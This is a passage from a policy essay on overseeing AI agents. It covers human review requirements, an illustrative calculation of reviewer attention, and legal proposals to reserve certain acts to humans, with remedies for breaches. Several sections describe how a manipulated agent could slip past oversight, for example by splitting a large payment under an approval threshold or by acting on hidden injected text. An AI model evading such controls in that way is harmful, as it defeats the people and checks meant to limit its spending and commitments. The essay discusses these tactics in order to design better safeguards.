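Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the policies also do harm because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the employee who reviews its output. Green would require an agency to show first that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence shows the proposed oversight works.

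The two-person rule is open to this objection. A city hesitant to let software identify people in the street may be reassured if two trained people confirm every match, although nobody has shown how many wrong matches they would stop.

One reply is that regulators can test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist would confirm that two names are in the log but, like a notary's stamp during the robo-signing scandal, would show little about whether anyone had checked properly. In an experiment, testers could slip known wrong matches into the reviewers' work and count how many they reject, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse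 the cases in which reviewers overrule a system. That is cheaper, but the records alone won't show whether reviewers who never overrule the system are inattentive or are working with very good software.

Anthropic's evidence supports Green's claim that people are poor reviewers. Green would ask whether to use a system at all if people cannot check it, but Anthropic kept the agent and had software do the checking. That seems defensible for a programmer's own files, since the programmer chose the agent and will suffer most from its mistakes. It is much harder to defend when the machine decides about someone who never agreed to its use, such as the visitor at the football ground.

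In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when something goes wrong, the operator protects the technology and its maker by taking the blame. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions had to take over at once. After the crash, public attention centred on the pilots' errors.

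In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the woman supervising the car from the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case supports the argument in part, because Uber had one person watch a car drive itself for hours, and few people can stay alert through that. But according to investigators, she had been streaming a television show on her phone. A supervisor can be at fault even when the job is badly designed, and a rule that excused every supervisor would give them little reason to pay attention.

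The better answer to Elish is probably to make the company liable as well. The AI Act partly does this by fining the businesses and authorities that supply or use a system, rather than the employee who reviews its output. But an employer can still dismiss the reviewer whose name is in the log. Like the signer of an affidavit, a reviewer who faces blame needs the power to slow the work down, and there should be some evidence that a person in that job can catch the errors.

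A consumer who approves a bad payment may have to bear the loss alone. If a developer knows that people miss about six in seven dangerous requests, adding another approval prompt mainly shifts the loss to the user.

### A hundred prompts or three reviews

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, one of them harmful, and its user has about nine minutes to check them. She could look at all 100 for five seconds each, or examine three of them for three minutes each.

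The chance that she catches the harmful action is the chance that she reviews it multiplied by the chance that she then recognises it. She is certain to be shown it if she gets 100 prompts, but she may not notice it. With only three reviews, she will probably notice it if it is among the three, but it may not be.

The table uses Anthropic's results for the quick prompts, although the company did not report how long its testers looked at each prompt. The assumption that reviewers recognise 80 per cent of harmful actions in a three-minute review is only illustrative.

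| How she spends the time | Harmful action is reviewed | She recognises it | She catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 quick prompts | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 100 quick prompts, at the late-session rate | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Three reviews, chosen at random | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Three reviews, chosen by software that flags 89% of harmful actions | 89% | 80% | 71% |

So three careful reviews are better than a hundred glances only if someone chooses the three well. The harmful action must have at least a 17 per cent chance of being among them, about six times its chance under random selection. The 80 per cent assumption matters less than the choice of actions. If she recognised only 40 per cent of the harmful actions she reviewed, well-chosen reviews would still catch about 36 per cent of all harmful actions.

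Blocking everything the software flags would catch 89 per cent of harmful actions, compared with 71 per cent when she reviews the flags. Her review can release harmless actions that the software stopped by mistake, but whenever she mistakes a harmful action for a harmless one, it goes through. That risk may be worth taking when a wrong block would have serious consequences, such as stopping the deposit on a flat on the day it is due. It makes little sense for an action she can easily repeat tomorrow.

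A law can't rely on one company's software to choose the three actions, so it would have to select them by type. How often each type comes up then matters more than how many types are on the list. Requiring approval to sell a house would take almost no attention, because most people's agents will not try it in a given year. Requiring approval for every email could use up the whole nine minutes by midday.

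She also has no more attention to give when she adds more agents. Three reviews a day cover 1.5 per cent of the actions of an agent that takes 200 a day, and 0.15 per cent if she runs ten such agents. A sensible limit would therefore apply to each person rather than each agent. Otherwise, ten developers could each send her a reasonable number of requests and together overwhelm her. A fourth request can usually wait until the next day, and some people will have changed their minds by then, as with handgun waiting periods.

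An agent, or an attacker who controls it, can avoid review under any fixed threshold by splitting up a large payment. If payments above €1,000 need approval, a manipulated agent can send €10,000 as fifty payments of €200. As with a spending mandate, somebody outside the agent has to keep a running total, and here the total must include payments sent by the same person's other agents.

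## Proposals for a list of acts closed to AI agents

If people can carefully review only a few of an agent's actions each day, someone has to choose which ones. Several writers want lawmakers or contracting parties to make part of that choice by listing reserved acts, meaning acts that a law, contract or system design leaves to a human rather than an AI agent. Existing lists offer limited help because lawmakers wrote those in mental capacity laws with human delegates in mind and those in electronic contract laws with paper in mind.

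### Valid unless the law lists it

The most developed proposal for contracts comes from Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina in Germany and Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school. Their paper, *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (2026), proposes EU-wide rules, perhaps as a set that the parties to a contract could choose to apply.

The proposals start from the rule that a contract made by an AI agent would be valid even if no human had reviewed it, and would bind whoever deployed the agent. The rule would not apply if the other side acted in bad faith or the agent evidently exceeded its authority. This largely follows the United Nations model law on automated contracting.

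A statute would then list transactions that no agent may conclude, or that need extra safeguards. Hacker and Holweg suggest three categories:

- disposals of core assets
- structural corporate acts, which would presumably include a merger
- commitments above a standard sum, for example €1 million, "depending on the sector"

For everything else, outsiders could treat an agent's authority as almost unlimited. If a company told its purchasing agent never to spend more than €50,000 on an order and the agent bought steel for €70,000, the company would have to pay unless the seller knew or should have known of the limit.

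Companies could choose from a set of standard grades to show the limits of an agent's authority. The agent would show its grade to people as a traffic-light colour and to other software as a machine-readable certificate. Hacker and Holweg think the certificate is necessary because people can talk a chatbot into saying almost anything. In 2023, users manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to an absurd offer. Clever wording can't change a certificate, because it is separate from the conversation.

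They apply this to Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a passenger he could get a discount. If the chatbot's grade had covered information and ordinary ticket sales but not discounts, the promise would have been void. That would have left the passenger worse off, since the tribunal made the airline pay. He had believed the airline's own website, and few travellers would know what an amber light excludes. The grades seem better suited to dealings between companies, whose software can check a certificate every time.

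### The German manager who may not sell land

Hacker and Holweg cite German commercial law as an example of such limits on human agents. The owner of a German business can appoint a *Prokurist*, a manager with a very broad, publicly registered power to act for the business. Under section 49 of the Commercial Code, this power covers every kind of deal that running a business involves, including deals that are unusual in the owner's trade.

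A Prokurist's authority has few exceptions. IHK Hannover, a chamber of commerce, explains that a Prokurist may not sell or mortgage land unless the owner has specifically granted that power. A Prokurist also may not close or sell the business, file for its insolvency, sign its annual accounts or appoint another Prokurist. Universität Siegen's *Die Prokura* adds the owner's private affairs, such as family and inheritance matters, and notes that further limits generally apply only between the owner and the Prokurist. Someone who deals with a Prokurist therefore has to know these exceptions but not the owner's private instructions.

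German law also has a lesser grade of authority, the "commercial power of attorney", with a longer list of restricted acts. Its holder needs a specific grant to sell or mortgage land, accept bills of exchange, take out loans or conduct lawsuits (Trans-Lex's *German Commercial Code*). Any other limit binds an outsider only if they knew or should have known of it (IHK's *Authorizations in Germany*). This is fairly close to a traffic-light system. The rule about land also exists in Switzerland (droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911)) and Austria (JUSLINE's *§ 49 UGB Umfang der Prokura*).

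But the rule about land is only a default. The owner can authorise a Prokurist to sell land, much as an American can expressly authorise an agent to make gifts. Section 49 is therefore a good precedent for treating some deals as unauthorised unless the principal has said otherwise, but a poor one for banning them. Hacker and Holweg put "non-delegable" and "presumptively ultra vires" (presumed to be outside the agent's authority) under one heading, although the two would work differently. A property company could authorise its agents in writing to sell flats if such sales were presumptively ultra vires, but not if they were non-delegable.

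Section 49 also contains no money limit. A Prokurist can order €5 million of steel and can even buy land, because the rule restricts only selling and mortgaging it. The German list protects what the business already owns but doesn't limit its spending. Hacker and Holweg's threshold adds such a limit, which is sensible for software that can spend a great deal before anyone checks.

### Manipulation and certainty

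Hacker and Holweg propose the list mainly because a prompt injection or a plain error could lead an agent into a catastrophic commitment, and because counterparties need to know in advance what an agent may do. They don't argue that an owner should stop and think before selling a company, although encouraging such caution is one of the official reasons Germans must see a notary to sell a house.

How long the list should last depends on the reason for having it. If agents became harder to trick than a careful human manager, the argument based on manipulation would mostly disappear and the list should shrink. A rule meant to make the owner think would still have a purpose, because the owner can be just as hasty when the agent is reliable.

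To know whether the list covers a deal, counterparties need categories that an outsider can recognise. A sum of €1 million meets this test, since both sides can see the price. "Core assets" are much harder to recognise. Someone buying twenty lorries from a haulage company can't easily tell whether they are a tenth of the fleet or all of it. Thresholds that vary by sector add more doubt, because a company may work in two sectors. A cautious buyer would ask for a human signature whenever it was unclear whether the list applied. This is little trouble for a sale of lorries, but in practice buyers would also ask for signatures on deals that the list doesn't cover.

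A €1 million limit would not protect most households. An agent could lose a pensioner's entire savings of €60,000 and stay far below the limit. Hacker and Holweg's paper leaves out consumer law, so this gap is not an error, but a list for consumers would need different criteria.

### Acts that belong to the person

*The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026) offers criteria that start from the individual. The essay appeared on Futurium, a European Commission website where contributors publish their own views. Stefano Valente worries that people will stop making their own decisions. For example, a user may ask an assistant to handle her inbox for a week, and it may send a reply that commits her to a financial arrangement. She authorised the assistant, but she never made that decision.

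The essay judges an act by four properties: whether anyone can undo it, how much it affects the user's interests, whether it expresses something essential about who she is, and whether there is time for a person to review it. Acts that are both fully irreversible and closely tied to identity form a "non-delegable core". No agent may perform them, however capable it is and even if the user consents. Valente wants the EU's AI Act, or rules made under it, to specify a minimum core. The examples include:

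- starting or ending an important relationship
- medical decisions with irreversible physical consequences
- public statements when the stakes are high
- irrevocable payments above a threshold that the user sets
- legal filings and binding contracts

The first three examples fit the test well, but the last does not. Buying a dozen eggs creates a binding contract but reveals nothing about who the buyer is. A sales tax return is a legal filing that a business can usually correct. Taken literally, the last item would ban the shopping agents that people already use. The payment threshold is also odd, because a user could set it at €10 million and in effect consent to almost anything, which the core is supposed to rule out.

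Valente's approach supplies a reason that would still apply if security were perfect. An agent might write a kinder letter ending a marriage than its user could, but something would still be wrong if the user had never written or even read it. That doesn't settle whether the law should forbid this. Someone who sends a friend to break off an engagement has behaved badly but broken no law, and it's hard to see why the law should treat sending software more severely.

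In a comment on the essay, a reader asks what happens when an agent creates another agent. Valente answers that this too belongs in the core and needs a human's approval every time. But Hacker and Holweg describe agents that routinely work in groups, with one dividing a task among the others. Requiring approval for each new agent would produce the stream of requests that people soon accept without reading, a danger Valente's essay describes.

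### A person at the last step

A rule could reserve one step in each important deal for people, instead of listing types of deals. Shaughnessy (2026) takes this position in *Agreements in the Era of Agentic AI*, a guest article for techUK, a British technology trade association. He would let agents gather information, draft contracts and check them. For high-value, high-risk commitments, "the final act of commitment", such as a signature, authorisation or irrevocable transfer, should remain with identified people who have authority to make it.

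Shaughnessy also proposes an "agentic certificate", a tamper-evident record of the agent's instructions and limits, the information it relied on and what it did. A court could use it to check whether the agent had done only what it was authorized to do. Shaughnessy is the chief legal officer of Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, so his employer has an interest in people continuing to sign. He calls full autonomy for such deals unwise in the near term, which doesn't rule it out later.

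Reserving the last step for a person is easy to administer and puts a human name on the contract. But a person may be able to contribute least at that step. If an agent has chosen the supplier, negotiated the price and recommended acceptance, a director with ten minutes to spare will probably sign, much as Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits that others had prepared. Her judgement might be more useful at the start, when the company decides what to buy. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions, which is weak evidence for this.

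### Contracts that require a human

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency*, would let the parties to a contract decide whether to close it to AI agents. Lawyers use *intuitu personae* for contracts that depend on one particular person, such as a commission for a portrait by a famous painter. She coins *intuitu homini* for contracts in which the parties limit or prohibit the use of automated systems. She expects these restrictions mainly in creative and intellectual work, such as novels, newspaper columns and music. The parties could put them in a single contract or in a framework agreement for later deals, and a trading platform could put them in the rules that all its members accept.

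If the contract has no such term, a provider does not breach it merely by having software do the work, on a strict reading of the principle that law should not disadvantage automation. The provider would have to choose and supervise the system with care instead of doing the work personally. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell finds the answer less certain for services that require a professional licence, such as an audit.

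A publisher probably knows better than a legislature whether readers care who writes a column. If a columnist promises to write the column personally and breaks that promise, the publisher can refuse it or claim damages, though it first has to prove that software wrote it. The consequences affect only the two of them, whereas a statutory ban can upset the plans of outsiders.

The stronger party could dictate the term. For example, a shop could ban customers' agents to stop them from comparing its prices with other shops'. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell therefore discusses a possible right for consumers to use digital assistants, under which traders could not block the assistants or treat their users worse. She does not think such a right could be absolute. Adapting a website costs a small business money, and bots can buy up concert tickets or hold many bookings at once. A restaurant should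 be able to stop an agent from reserving six tables while its user decides.

EU law already bars businesses from fully automating some decisions. For instance, the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to decide users' complaints about content moderation solely by automated means. The rule protects users and does not stop them from having an AI agent write their complaints.

### The case against a list

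Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the law on human agents helps identify what can go wrong with AI agents but is the wrong tool for preventing it. The threat of having to pay damages does not deter software, but engineers can build in limits that it can't exceed.

An agent can usually buy something only through an API, a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. Either the shop's program or the bank's can reject the request. Desai and Riedl imagine Marla, a historian who asks her agent to obtain anything on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book for $24 million, a price that two sellers' pricing programs have reached by reacting to each other. (A book about flies was priced this way in 2011.) The agent tries to buy it, but the price exceeds Marla's credit limit, so the card company declines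 the purchase without needing a statute that forbids it.

This argument is strong where money is concerned. The credit limit stops the purchase, while a statute would mostly determine who bears the loss afterwards. Marla can also ask her bank to alert her to payments above $250, and she can dispute a payment later. Desai and Riedl add that if a developer's agents cause too many returns, shops will refuse to deal with them.

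A credit limit would block a $24 million purchase, but a $10,000 limit would still let a $9,000 book through, because the limit reflects what the bank will lend Marla, not what she wants to spend. Businesses often order on invoice, so the contract binds them before a bank is involved. Card companies also can't stop an agent from sending an email that resigns from its user's job. Desai and Riedl also acknowledge that an agent with full control of a computer can get around some of the barriers that APIs create.

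Even a list that works burdens some people more than others. A man who cannot use his hands might rely on an agent to send money and file court papers. If the law makes him complete each reserved act on a screen that the agent can't operate, he may need a human helper, who will then see his bank balance and could be less trustworthy than the software. English law lets a testator who can't hold a pen direct someone else to sign. A list of reserved acts could likewise require the person to make the decision but let software carry out an exact instruction.

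Closing acts to agents would also harm busy people. A carer who works nights and has until midnight to appeal against a benefits decision may be better off with an appeal her agent files than with none. Valente recognises that people under pressure gain the most from agents and are the least able to supervise them, and proposes limits that adapt to the user's capacity. Such limits could protect them, but the system would have to judge each user's capacity, and some competent adults would have fewer rights over their own affairs than their neighbours.

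Human delegates can already perform many of the acts on these lists. A Prokurist with the right grant can sell land, and a solicitor can file a claim. If an owner may entrust a factory sale to a manager hired last month, a ban on entrusting it to software needs a justification. The risk that software will be deceived isn't enough on its own, because people can be deceived too. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers, worth about $25 million in total, after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

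A better justification is that a manager, unlike an AI agent, owes the owner a duty of loyalty and may have to pay for exceeding his authority. Another is that a single hidden text can mislead thousands of copies of the same agent on the same day, whereas a trick that works on one manager may fail on the next. These differences support a stricter default for software, such as requiring the owner to expressly authorize each dangerous type of deal, but they do not clearly support a ban that the owner cannot lift.

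### Thirty orders of €40,000

Suppose the law bars agents from any deal above €1 million. A furniture maker's agent reads a false report of a timber shortage and, in one afternoon, orders €40,000 of timber from each of 30 suppliers. The company now owes €1.2 million. Each order was below the limit, so the rule never applied, and each supplier saw an ordinary order from an agent with authority to place it. Hacker and Holweg's proposal contains no rule for adding up such orders.

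The agent may have split the purchase only because one supplier didn't have enough timber, so a rule that required intent to evade would miss this case. Under American law, for example, banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit into smaller ones is a crime only if the depositor does it to avoid the report. EU procurement law is a better model. A public body may not split a purchase if the effect is to keep it below the threshold for a public tender, unless it has objective reasons.

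With a cumulative limit of €1 million, the first 25 orders would use up the whole allowance and the 26th would fail. To get that result, somebody would have to settle several details:

- The period. If the count restarts every calendar month, the agent can place 25 orders on 31 January and 25 more on 1 February, which makes €2 million in two days. A rolling period of 30 days prevents this.
- Which orders belong together. A supermarket chain may place thousands of routine orders a week, and a cap on all of them would empty its shelves. The limit would have to cover related orders, such as those for the same material or project.
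- Whose orders count. Besides all of the company's own agents, the total should probably include those of its subsidiaries.
- What amount counts. A three-year lease at €40,000 a month is a commitment of €1.44 million on the day the company signs it, although the first payment looks small.

Two agents can also overspend if they check the balance at the same moment. If €40,000 remains, both will see enough money and order. The system therefore has to reserve the sum before an order goes out and release it if the order fails, as a hotel does when it blocks an amount on a guest's card.

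The hardest problem is that no supplier can see the other 29 orders. Marla's card handles this well because every shop checks with the same bank, which knows what she has already spent. Companies that buy on invoice have no such shared check. They could create one by keeping a central ledger, outside the agents' control, that issues a certificate for each order stating that €40,000 of authority has been reserved for it. The supplier would then need to check only that certificate. This would extend Hacker and Holweg's machine-readable grades from a fixed limit to a live balance.

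A company can set up such a ledger without any new law, and has good reason to. Requiring every timber merchant by law to check a balance before accepting a €40,000 order would heavily burden people who have done nothing wrong. Cumulative limits therefore seem to belong in the company's own systems and in payment services, while a statutory list is better confined to single deals that both sides can recognise.

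### What happens to a deal that breaks the rule

A list must also state what happens when an AI agent performs a closed act. The table compares four possible rules for a case in which a haulage company's AI agent sells 20 lorries for €1.1 million, although the law reserves sales of that size to humans. German law already applies the third rule to contracts made by a human agent who lacked authority.

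| Effect of the breach | Who can get out of the sale | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Void: the contract never had any effect | Both sides | The buyer can escape if lorry prices fall, although the rule exists to protect the seller |
| Voidable: the contract is valid until the seller cancels it | The seller | The seller can wait to see how prices move |
| Awaiting approval: the contract takes effect only if the seller approves it | The seller, and usually the buyer until the seller approves | The buyer has to wait for an answer |
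| Binding, with compensation | Neither side | The seller may find nobody who can pay for its loss |

Desai and Riedl explain why the law can't always side with the principal. If it did, principals would keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, and soon nobody would deal with agents. A right to cancel with no deadline invites the same problem.

For a single large sale, the German rule looks best. The buyer can ask the company for a decision, and if the company does not approve the sale within two weeks, approval counts as refused. Until the company approves, the buyer can also withdraw, unless it knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. A person at the company then reviews one unusual deal, which is a good use of limited attention. The rule works less well for AI agents because they have no money. A buyer misled by a human agent about his authority can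 often claim against him personally, but with an AI agent the law would need to make someone else liable, probably the company that deployed it or the one that supplied it.

The 30 timber orders should be treated differently. If everything above the cumulative limit were void, the last five suppliers would lose their contracts even though their orders looked just like the first 25. If the agent had sent all 30 at once, nobody could tell which five were the last. It would be fairer to hold the furniture maker to the orders, except any placed with a supplier that had planted the false report, and to let the furniture maker claim its loss from whoever was responsible.

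Fast markets raise the same problem, because by the time anyone notices a mistake, the goods may have changed hands several times. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about mispriced cryptocurrency, the platform cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell suggests reading such a clause as a ban on undoing the trade that still allows compensation claims afterwards. EU rules for systems that settle payments and securities trades make the same distinction. Leaving the trade in place protects everyone who relied on it, and a compensation claim can still take the windfall from the person who got it.

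The law could also act against the agent's supplier. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell describes how a breach of design rules might lead to fines or the loss of a certificate, and how a court might also refuse to attribute the agent's decision to the consumer or might presume that the consumer made a mistake. This puts pressure on the business that can prevent the breach.

These remedies do little for the most personal acts on Valente's list. A court can declare a sale of lorries void and order the buyer to return them, but it can't make readers forget a public accusation or reverse an operation. For such acts a rule has to work beforehand, through a system that prevents the agent from taking the last step. Desai and Riedl's engineering is therefore needed most for acts that have no price and so can't be stopped by a credit limit.
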